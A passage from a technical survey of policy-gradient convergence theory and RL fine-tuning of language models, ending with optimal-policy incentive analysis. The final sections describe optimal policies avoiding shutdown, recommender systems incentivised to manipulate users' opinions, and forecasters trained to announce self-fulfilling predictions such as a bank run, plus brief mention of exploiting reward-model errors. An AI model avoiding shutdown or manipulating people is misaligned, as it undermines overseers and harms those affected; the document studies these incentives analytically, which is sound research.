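*Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) analyses a form of PPO that penalises the KL divergence from the current policy instead of clipping. For a suitable penalty, its update is equivalent to a TRPO update. Each round trains a critic, then uses its $Q$-values in a mirror-descent update to compute the logits of the ideal next policy. The actor network can't copy that policy exactly, so the algorithm trains it by regression to match the new logits. The regression uses states visited by the current policy but draws actions uniformly, so the fit is also good for actions the policy rarely takes.

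After $K$ rounds, the best policy found so far falls short of optimal by an amount of order $1/\sqrt K$. The proof again assumes that the networks can represent every policy's $Q$-values and that the current policies cover the states and actions that matter. The number of inner training steps per round grows like $K^6$, which is about a trillion for 100 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

The required widths are larger still. The table sets $R$ and all unspecified constants to 1.

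| Guarantee | Growth of the required width | 100 updates | 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, plain gradient to a stationary point | $R^{18}T^8$ | $10^{16}$ | $10^{32}$ |
| Wang and colleagues, NPG to the optimum | $R^{10}T^6$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{24}$ |
| Liu and colleagues, PPO variant to the optimum | $R^{10}K^{18}$ | $10^{36}$ | $10^{72}$ |

The exponents are high because the approximation errors shrink slowly with width. For the plain gradient, one error term is proportional to $\sqrt T\,m^{-1/8}$, so reducing it to $1/\sqrt T$ requires $m$ to grow like $T^8$. The exponent of 18 looks higher than necessary, since substituting Liu and colleagues' error bounds into their main theorem gives a requirement of about $K^{12}$. These widths are sufficient for the proofs, but nobody has shown that narrower networks must fail.

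### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

Near-linear theory can't explain how a network learns useful features, because in that theory the features stay close to their random starting values. Agazzi and Lu (2020), in *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks*, divide the sum over neurons by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$. Small movements of the neurons then no longer add up to a large change in the output, so the neurons have to move substantially. As the width goes to infinity, training in this mean-field regime becomes a smooth flow of a probability distribution over possible neurons.

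Agazzi and Lu prove that if the flow converges, the limiting policy is optimal for reward plus an entropy bonus. The argument is easiest to follow in a bandit with continuous actions. Let each neuron contribute an output weight times a feature $\phi(a;w)$, and suppose that every possible kind of neuron is present. At a stationary point, no neuron gains from changing its output weight, so for every $w$

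$$\int\phi(a;w)\,\big(r(a)-\tau f(a)-V\big)\,\pi(a)\,da=0,$$

where $f$ gives the logits, $\tau$ is the temperature and $V$ is the regularised value. If combinations of the features can approximate any function, the bracket must be zero for every action. The logits are then $r(a)/\tau$ plus a constant, which is the optimal policy for the regularised problem.

Training an ordinary network can get stuck because no existing neuron provides the change that would help. Here, the neurons are varied enough that one always does at any finite time, but the flow might lose this variety in the limit. Agazzi and Lu address this by showing that near any suboptimal stationary point, the output weights of some neurons would grow steadily and carry the flow away from that point.

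The theorem does not prove that the flow converges. The distribution of neurons might keep changing forever, or some weights might grow without limit. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, and it assumes exact gradients and vanishingly small steps. A wide enough finite network follows the flow for any fixed training time, but the width needed could increase with the training time. Even if the flow converges, the entropy bonus still biases the limiting policy.

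Agazzi and Lu trained an 800-neuron network on a bandit and on a problem with 100 states and 100 actions. In the second, they calculated exactly how often the policy visited each state. They built both problems so that a random five-neuron network gave the optimal logits. The gap to the optimum fell steadily in every run, though at different rates. This fits the theorem, but the trained network was 160 times as wide as the one that defined the solution.

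### Forcing the flow to converge

*Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized MDPs with Neural Network Approximation* (Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues, 2022) proves that the objective never falls along the mean-field flow. To prove convergence, the paper adds a second penalty, $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$ times the KL divergence between the distribution of neurons and a fixed prior. With a Gaussian prior, this amounts to weight decay plus random noise in every update. If $\sigma$ is large enough, the distribution of neurons converges exponentially fast to the unique maximiser of the objective with both penalties.

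The necessary penalty can be severe. Kerimkulov and colleagues work out the constants for a one-state example. With rewards of size at most 1, a temperature of 0.1, a rescaling function bounded by 1 and a standard Gaussian prior, their formulas require $\sigma^2/2$ to exceed 9. Moving away from the prior can raise expected reward by at most about 2, so the optimal distribution's KL divergence from the prior is at most about $2/9$. The guarantee therefore applies to a network that changes little from the prior. They describe the large-$\sigma$ case as intermediate between the near-linear and mean-field regimes. Neither they nor Agazzi and Lu prove that a network free to learn whatever features it needs will converge.

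### Two results from May 2026

Two papers from May 2026 prove exponential convergence beyond tables, but neither covers networks whose features change during training.

*Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) studies log-linear policies with an entropy bonus, where states and actions can be continuous. The features stay fixed, and every policy's regularised $Q$-values must be linear in them, apart from a term that depends only on the state. Under these conditions, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, the gap between the regularised objective and its optimum shrinks exponentially.

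The proof uses the entropy bonus, which here penalises the KL divergence from a reference distribution over actions, to keep the parameters bounded. Under the paper's main condition on the features, this divergence goes to infinity whenever the parameters do, apart from parameter changes that don't affect the policy. The regularised objective never gets worse during training, so the parameters stay within a bounded region, where the gradient is large enough for exponential convergence. The rate depends on the starting parameters and could be very slow.

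The condition is that, for any non-trivial combination of the features, the set of actions that maximise that combination has probability zero under the reference distribution. Some smooth features of continuous actions, such as sines and cosines, satisfy this. No features of a finite set of actions can satisfy it, because each action has positive probability. With $K$ actions and a uniform reference, the divergence never exceeds $\log K$, so it can't keep the parameters bounded. The theorem therefore excludes policies that choose from a finite list, such as those that choose the next word in a text. Chen and colleagues also give a continuous example with piecewise-linear features, in which the divergence levels off at $\log 3$.

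Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Global Convergence of Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, do without policy parameters. In each state, the policy is a distribution over continuous actions, such as the forces a robot's motors apply. The method moves actions sampled from it by

$$a\leftarrow a+\eta\,\nabla_aQ(s,a)+\sqrt{2\tau\eta}\;\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is random Gaussian noise and $Q$ includes future entropy bonuses. The gradient term moves each action towards a better one nearby, and the noise keeps the distribution spread out. NPG makes sampled actions more or less likely, whereas this method changes the actions themselves.

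Zhu and colleagues assume a bounded reward with a quadratic penalty on large actions, and prove exponential convergence in continuous time. With a small constant step size, the method converges to within an error proportional to the step size. With shrinking steps, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ updates to reach error $\varepsilon$. They need no coverage assumption because the factor for how often the policy visits each state cancels, as it does in NPG. But the method requires the exact gradient of $Q$ in every state and gives each state its own distribution, so the result is a continuous-action counterpart of the tabular theory and doesn't cover the shared parameters of a neural network. If $Q$ has several separate peaks, actions can move between them only through noise, so convergence can be extremely slow at low temperatures.

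### How practical training departs from the theory

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared practical algorithms with the theory behind them. The gradient estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient, and the learned value networks failed to fit the true values. The surrogate objective, which the algorithm maximises within each batch, did not match the true reward landscape. *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019), which summarises these experiments, reports that the gradient estimates got worse as training went on and as tasks became harder. Using the value network as a baseline reduced their variance only marginally compared with no baseline.

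The algorithms still learned working policies. An estimate that correlates weakly with the gradient still points uphill on average, and many small steps can add up to progress. This noise mainly conflicts with the batch sizes that the neural theorems assume, which for NPG grow like $T^2$ per update. The poor value estimates conflict more directly with Wang and colleagues' proof, because their algorithm computes the gradient from the critic's values, so errors in those values can bias its direction.

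Long training can also cause loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found it in both image classification and reinforcement learning when the task kept changing. Standard deep networks eventually learned no better than a shallow network. The remedy that worked was to keep adding variety, for example by resetting a small fraction of little-used neurons to random weights.

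A changing policy can cause similar trouble even when the environment is fixed, because it changes the states the network is trained on and the values it has to predict. Moalla and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, trained PPO on Atari games and simulated robots and found that the rank of the network's features fell, meaning the hidden layer's outputs varied in fewer independent directions. The networks also became less able to fit new targets, and in the worst cases performance collapsed. PPO's limit on policy changes did not prevent this, and the limit became less effective as the features deteriorated.

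These findings are evidence against the near-linear picture for such networks, because the rank of the features could not fall much if they stayed close to their random starting values. The mean-field proof relies on the network always containing every kind of neuron, and a finite network that loses variety no longer meets this condition even approximately. The noise that Kerimkulov and colleagues add has a similar purpose to the random resets, but their theorem requires much more regularisation than engineers would normally use.

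Larger networks do not reliably solve the problem. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Castanyer et al., 2025) notes that scaling up networks in reinforcement learning often makes performance worse, and attributes this to data that changes during training combined with poorly behaved gradients. In the near-linear theorems, by contrast, extra width only reduces the error.

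### The conditions against practice

The table compares the conditions of the near-linear theorems with practical training.

| Condition | What the proofs require | Evidence from practice | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | at least $T^6$ neurons in one layer, up to constants | DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025 trained partly with policy gradients, has 671 billion parameters in total, fewer than the $10^{12}$ neurons for 100 updates | No, unless the unspecified constants are tiny |
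| Movement from the starting weights | small enough that the features hardly change | feature rank fell in PPO networks trained from random weights | No in those networks; unknown for most large ones |
| Accurate value estimates | error that vanishes as the width grows | value networks failed to fit the true values in Ilyas and colleagues' tests | No where tested |
| State coverage | bounded ratios between the optimal policy's visits and the current policy's | measuring the ratios requires an optimal policy's visits, which engineers rarely know | Unknown |
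| Fixed environment | the same rewards and transitions throughout | true of an unchanging simulator, false if engineers revise the reward or the tasks | Depends on the set-up |
| Step size | $1/\sqrt T$, and for the plain gradient also small relative to its smoothness | engineers choose step sizes by trial, usually without knowing the smoothness constant | Unknown |
| Number of steps | about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates, each with at least as many critic steps as neurons, up to constants | practical algorithms take only a few gradient steps per batch | No for the inner steps |

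Large language models differ from the other networks in how far their weights move. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) found that reinforcement learning left 70% to 95% of the parameters effectively unchanged. This resembles near-linear training but doesn't prove that the training is near-linear, because a small change in the weights can still change the features. These models also start from pretrained weights, while the proofs use properties of random initial weights.

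Coverage and step size are more important to measure than width, although coverage is the hardest condition to check. There is no known example in which training fails because a network is narrower than $T^6$, and the 800-neuron network succeeded. Poor coverage, however, can stop training even with a separate parameter for every state and action, as in the 602-state chain, and too large a step can leave a learner choosing between two arms stuck for a very long time.

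## Does reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model reach the best policy?

Engineers usually apply policy gradients to a language model only after pretraining has taught it to write sensible text, so training starts from a policy that already gives good answers some of the time. According to recent theory, whether that start is enough to reach the best policy depends on the algorithm.

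### A bandit whose arms are whole responses

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but theorists often simplify by treating the complete response as a single action instead of counting each token as one. The model receives a prompt $x$, writes a response $y$, and gets a single reward $r(x,y)$, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Each prompt is then a bandit problem whose arms are all the possible responses.

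With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible responses of a thousand tokens. A policy that gave them all equal probability would almost certainly never find a correct one. What matters is how much probability pretraining has already put on good responses. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this by response coverage,

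$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y^*_x\,|\,x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal Y^*_x$ is the set of optimal responses to $x$. This is the average number of samples the model needs to produce an optimal response, so smaller is better. If a model succeeds a quarter of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, its response coverage is $(4+100)/2=52$. A single prompt that the model can never answer makes the average infinite.

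Best-of-$N$ sampling, a simple alternative to training, draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. It misses the optimum with probability at most $\mathcal C/N$, so how well it works depends directly on the base model's coverage, $\mathcal C$. Huang and colleagues ask which training algorithms can also reach a near-optimal policy with resources polynomial in that coverage.

The most common algorithm in the experiments below is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO therefore needs no value network. It updates the policy with a clipped objective like PPO's.

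### Coverage collapse

Good coverage at the start does not guarantee fast training. Huang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE with exact gradients and a separate logit for every response. For any target accuracy $\varepsilon\le1/64$, they construct a problem with one prompt:

| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | $1$ | $1/6$ |
| Second best | $1-3\varepsilon$ | $1/3$ |
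| About $1/\varepsilon$ worthless ones | $0$ | $1/2$ in total, shared equally |

The base model needs only six samples on average to produce the best response. But with any step size $\alpha$ up to $1/5$, the number of steps before the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal and stays there is at least

$$\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

This holds with any KL penalty towards the base model, including none. Early in training, the response coverage rises from 6 to the order of $e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$ while the expected reward keeps increasing. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

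The cause is the same as in the three-armed bandit with a good second choice. In an example with $\varepsilon=0.01$, a step size of $1/5$ and no penalty, the rewards are 1 for the best response, 0.97 for the second-best and 0 for a hundred worthless responses, each with a probability of 0.5%. The mean reward is 0.49. The first update raises the second-best response's logit by 0.032 and the best response's by only 0.017, because the policy gives the second-best response twice as often. Each worthless response's logit falls by 0.0005, because each is so rare.

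The worthless responses therefore lose probability mainly because the second-best response's logit rises relative to theirs, and it also rises relative to the best response's logit. In the phase that the proof tracks, the best response is never more than four times as likely as all the worthless ones combined, so its probability falls close to zero as theirs does. Meanwhile, the mean reward rises from 0.49 towards 0.97. By a rough calculation, the best response's probability drops below one in a billion before it starts to recover, and the recovery takes at least billions of steps.

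Penalizing divergence from the base model discourages the collapse, since the base model gives the best response a sixth of the time. Suppose the objective is reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. The optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its base probability times $e^{\eta r}$. For this policy to be within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward, $1/\eta$ can be at most about $2.2\,\varepsilon$. A penalty this weak noticeably counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become extremely rare. A stronger penalty could prevent the collapse, but the final policy would then not be within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward.

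The weak penalty still helps. Without it, the lower bound rises to $\frac{2}{315\alpha}e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$. With a step size of $1/5$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is about 680 steps with the penalty and $4\times10^{25}$ without it. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the bound is about 57 billion steps even with the penalty.

The collapse reduces reward only slightly in this construction. A policy that always gives the second-best response earns $3\varepsilon$ less than the optimum, so with $\varepsilon=0.001$ it earns 0.997 instead of 1. The effect on behaviour is larger, because the model almost never gives the highest-reward response for an exponentially long time.

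The construction also needs at least three reward levels. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 and each response has its own logit. An exact gradient step then raises the logit of every correct response and lowers the logit of every incorrect one, so coverage can only improve. The theorem is therefore most relevant to graded rewards, such as scores from a model trained to predict human ratings.

### Resetting the reference

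Huang and colleagues show that a strong penalty can work if its reference changes. Their scheme repeats two steps: make the current policy the new reference, then train for a while on reward minus the penalty. If the second step is solved exactly, this is mirror descent with a KL penalty. After $t$ rounds, each response's probability is proportional to its base probability times $e^{t\eta r}$, and the shortfall is at most

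$$\frac{\log\mathcal C_{\text{base}}}{\eta\,t}.$$

As with NPG, the best response gains on the second best at a constant rate, no matter how rare it is. With $\eta=1$, about 1,800 rounds guarantee a shortfall below 0.001 if the response coverage is 6, and about 13,800 if it is a million.

Real training solves each round only approximately, and the errors can add up. Huang and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence between each new policy and its exact target is at most $1/(64\,\mathcal C_{\text{base}}T^2\log(eT))$, nearly the same bound holds after $T$ rounds, with $2\,\mathcal C_{\text{base}}$ in place of $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}$. On most prompts, every policy during training also gives optimal responses at least half as often as the base model. For a coverage of $\mathcal C_{\text{base}} = 6$ and $T = 1{,}800$ rounds, the permitted divergence is about $10^{-10}$, and the guarantee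 about optimal responses holds on at least 83% of prompts.

One algorithm that can meet this requirement is a simplified PPO without clipping. In each round, it samples a batch of responses from the current policy and takes many gradient steps on that batch, with a penalty towards the policy that produced it. The total number of gradient steps grows like

$$\frac{\mathcal C_{\text{base}}\,B^3}{\varepsilon^3},$$

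up to constants and logarithms. The number of samples grows in the same way, multiplied by roughly the number of features. $B$ is the largest length of a feature vector times the length of the weight vector that gives the rewards.

This guarantee assumes a log-linear policy whose features come from pretraining and stay frozen, and a reward that is exactly linear in those features. Real fine-tuning usually changes the features, and nobody has shown that rewards for long written answers are linear in them. The guarantee covers the fourth bandit of Lin and colleagues, where ordinary softmax training can fail despite linear rewards. But from the bad start, the best arm's probability is about $10^{-18}$, and the bound on the number of steps is inversely proportional to that probability.

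The polynomial bound is also large. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, $1/\varepsilon^3$ is a billion, far above the lower bound of 680 steps for REINFORCE with a penalty. If we ignore the unspecified constants, the exponential bound exceeds $1/\varepsilon^3$ only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0001.

Huang and colleagues simulated training with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. A hundred responses had reward 0, and the best response started with probability $1/16$. With exact gradients and a weak penalty for moving away from the base model, REINFORCE took 7,364 steps to reach a mean reward of 0.99. With a stronger penalty, it took 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps and 520 with a reset every 10.

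Some engineers, including the developers of DeepSeek-R1, already reset the reference policy. Many others keep it fixed or use no penalty, and commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, clipping limits the noise from responses whose probability has changed a lot. It is still unknown whether clipping can preserve coverage without a penalty.

### When every sampled response gets the same reward

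A learner also needs successes to learn from, a difficulty that is hidden when gradients are assumed to be exact. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of the model's reward on that prompt is small. The gradient is an average of $(r-\bar r)\nabla\log\pi(y|x)$, so it can be large only if rewards often differ from their mean $\bar r$. It is therefore close to zero for prompts the model almost always fails, as well as for those it almost always solves.

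If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is 0.01. The same result applies to PPO. Optimisers such as Adam do not fix this, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, and the other prompts still dominate it.

GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which greatly amplifies a rare success. In a group of eight with one correct response, that response gets an advantage of about 2.6. But with a success rate of one in 10,000, only 0.08% of groups contain a success. In the rest, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

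More efficient algorithms can't entirely avoid this dependence on the base model. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study algorithms that maximise reward with a KL penalty. They prove lower bounds on how many times such an algorithm must sample from the model, and these bounds depend on coverage. They count these samples separately from the responses that someone has to score. Poor coverage can therefore make training require a lot of computation as well as a lot of feedback.

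### New solutions or more reliable old ones?

If coverage limits what training can reach, a trained model should mostly solve problems that its base model could already solve with enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is the expected reward when correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones earn 0. Pass@256 indicates how many problems the model can practically solve by repeated sampling.

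Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on mathematics, and other models on programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@1, but the base models overtook them on pass@$k$ as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

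Base models can solve hard problems through valid reasoning, not just lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the responses to 25 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset that the base model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one response contained valid reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Adding a small KL penalty towards the base model left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128, so the penalty did not preserve coverage in this test.

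Falling pass@256 resembles coverage collapse, but the mechanism in Huang and colleagues' theorem can't fully explain it because the rewards here were 0 or 1. Sampling noise or parameters shared among problems must also contribute. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decline to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem one time in eight, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is almost exactly 1. Further updates on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but they still narrow the range of responses the model gives.

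They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems. Their own method gives most of the weight to problems where all eight sampled responses failed, and makes those responses less likely.

| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| After GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| After Chen and colleagues' method | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

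AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its pass@256 differences amount to two or three problems. The changes on individual problems are more informative. After ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. The overall decline that Yue and colleagues observed is therefore compatible with some real gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise traces falling pass@$k$ to the loss of problems that the base model solved only rarely.

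Pass@256 can also rise during training. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the small model OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that training only made existing abilities more reliable. The base model could already solve 94.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, which left little room for training to add new abilities.

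Longer training may improve the policy further. ProRL, a 2025 method by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, combines prolonged training with resets of the reference model. The resets address the risk that the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference could come to dominate the objective and slow learning. Liu and colleagues argue that the trained model can solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. This fits the theory of resets, but the runs were also unusually long, so the result alone does not show how much the resets contributed.

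The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can find new solutions comes from tasks in which researchers can check every step. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time. They gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for its output limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts at each, but after GRPO training it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several valid rules into a single step, although the reward depended only on the format and the final symbol.

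The result also held for Qwen3-4B, trained to simplify logic circuits. After supervised training taught it single steps, the model rarely solved the overlong problems, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it was tested on 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, and solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them respectively, with 16 attempts per problem.

Besides merging steps, a model can reach new solutions by becoming more accurate at steps it can already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a solution has 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about twice in 100,000 attempts, and 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. Raising the accuracy of each step to 95%, which the model could learn from shorter problems,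 gives a success rate of 21%. Coverage of the hard problem at the start of training would not predict this gain, because the gain comes from training on other problems, which updates the same parameters the model uses for the hard one.

*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on physics problems rarely taught a model to handle a mechanism that its base model had never solved in 64 samples. Neither a different reward nor more training changed this result.

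*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. In a small artificial world trained with GRPO, the outcome depended on the expected number of response groups that contained a success with the new action. When that number was above a threshold, the model adopted the new action and used it across different rules. Otherwise, training strengthened the old behaviour. At a success rate of one in 10,000 and eight responses per group, the expected number is 0.08 in a run of 100 groups and 80 in a run of 100,000. A base model that seems unable to adopt a new action in a short run could therefore do so in a longer one. However, the threshold comes from a single artificial task, and the formula fitted there failed to predict results for new model sizes or lower learning rates.

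Engineers can also supply the missing successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models received guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond their limits, followed by reinforcement learning. The combination raised both pass@1 and pass@256.

### What a reward plateau shows

Reward usually rises during fine-tuning and then levels off, which can look like convergence to the best policy. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied these curves in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the average reward $R$ on held-out mathematics problems, as a function of the computation $x$ spent on training, with an S-shaped curve:

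$$R(x)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(x_{\text{mid}}/x)^b}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting reward, $A$ is the ceiling, $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the point where half the gain has been made, and $b$ controls how steeply the curve rises. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer. The software that sampled responses and the software that computed updates had been assigning slightly different probabilities to the same text, and the extra precision reduced this mismatch. Changing the loss function also changed the ceiling. The original plateau therefore reflected the training recipe, not a limit of the model or the problems.

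A curve fitted during a long plateau can also miss a later rise. For the three-armed bandit, such a curve would have put the ceiling near 0.9 instead of 1.0.

A more direct test compares a trained model's pass@1 with its base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues did this for six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, on 821 held-out problems. Each trained model's pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. A policy that always gave one of the correct answers the base model can find in 256 attempts would close that gap. Because the problems were held out, part of the gap may reflect a failure to generalise from the training problems.

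In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77% between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, while pass@1 on held-out problems stayed at about 72%. The training objective was therefore still improving while held-out performance was flat. Even at 77%, the policy was not close to optimal on that objective, because each training problem has a correct answer and the best policy would score close to 100%.

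When the reward comes from a model that predicts human ratings, nobody knows the highest achievable score, so a plateau in the reward doesn't show how far the policy is from optimal. The response that earns the highest score may also exploit the reward model's errors.

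## What would have to be true for an optimal-policy argument to predict a trained system?

Optimal-policy incentive analysis infers behaviour from what would earn the most reward, without accounting for the algorithm, the network or the length of training. All three affect which policy training reaches, so the analysis predicts a trained system's behaviour only if several conditions hold.

### Three versions of the analysis

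Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what optimal policies have in common when the reward function is unknown. They define a state's power as the reward per step that an optimal policy could collect from the next step on, averaged over a distribution of reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

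Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the system can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average reward. A state from which the system can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3.

Turner and colleagues' main theorems cover every way of reassigning a reward function's rewards to different states. When the system maximises average reward over an unlimited future, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reassignments. If the system can settle in any of 100 states, one of which is shutdown, and all the rewards differ, shutdown is the best choice in 1% of reassignments. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than pick them at random.

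*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a diagram of causes and effects to identify possible incentives. If a path of arrows runs from the system's decision through some variable to its reward, the system may have an "instrumental control incentive" on that variable, meaning that under every optimal policy, the decision's effect on the variable changes expected reward. For example, suppose a system is rewarded for clicks on the posts it recommends. The posts influence users' opinions, which influence what they click, so the diagram allows an incentive to manipulate opinions. Designers can remove that path by basing the reward on a separate model's prediction of what users would have clicked with their original opinions. The diagram shows where an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is.

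*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that forecast events. A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast earns the highest expected score. Most work on such rules assumes that the forecast can't affect the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. But people act on forecasts of bank failures or share prices, and this can change the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper rules can then reward a forecaster for manipulating the world.

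### A forecaster that makes its own forecasts true

Suppose a forecaster can announce a 2%, 50% or 90% chance of some event, and people react in a way that makes any of these announcements accurate. The reward is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast $p$ that makes itself true has an expected reward of

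$$1-\big[p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2\big]=1-p(1-p).$$

This gives 0.98 for announcing 2%, 0.91 for 90% and 0.75 for 50%. All three forecasts are accurate, but the 2% forecast scores highest because it makes the event easiest to predict. Incentive analysis therefore predicts that the forecaster will announce 2%, whether or not the event would make people better off.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the preference for predictable outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper rule, a self-fulfilling forecast that lies between others never scores best, which rules out 50% here. Which extreme forecast scores best depends on the rule. They construct an exponential rule that keeps the best-scoring forecasts for two-outcome events close to accurate, and under that rule the 90% forecast would score best.

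### Does training credit the forecaster with its influence?

In policy-gradient training, the forecaster samples an announcement, people react, and the resulting reward changes the probability of making that announcement again. Because the reward includes the effect of people's reactions, the example is an ordinary three-armed bandit in which announcing 2% is the best arm.

Supervised training on recorded outcomes treats each outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. If $f(p)$ is the probability of the event after the forecast $p$, the average update is proportional to $f(p)-p$. This is zero for all three forecasts, so training has no tendency to replace one with another. The slope of the expected reward has an extra term:

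$$\underbrace{2\big(f(p)-p\big)}_{\text{accuracy}}+\underbrace{(2p-1)\,f'(p)}_{\text{influence on the event}}.$$

Supervised training follows only the accuracy term. When a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the influence term pushes forecasts above 50% higher and forecasts below 50% lower.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after forecast $p$ is

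$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are accurate. The table shows where small steps lead with the Brier score. A policy gradient that samples forecasts close to the current one follows the full slope.

| Starting forecast | Final forecast, recorded outcomes | Chance of a run | Final forecast, full slope | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10% | 10% | 3% | 8% |
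| 55% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 95% |
| 70% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

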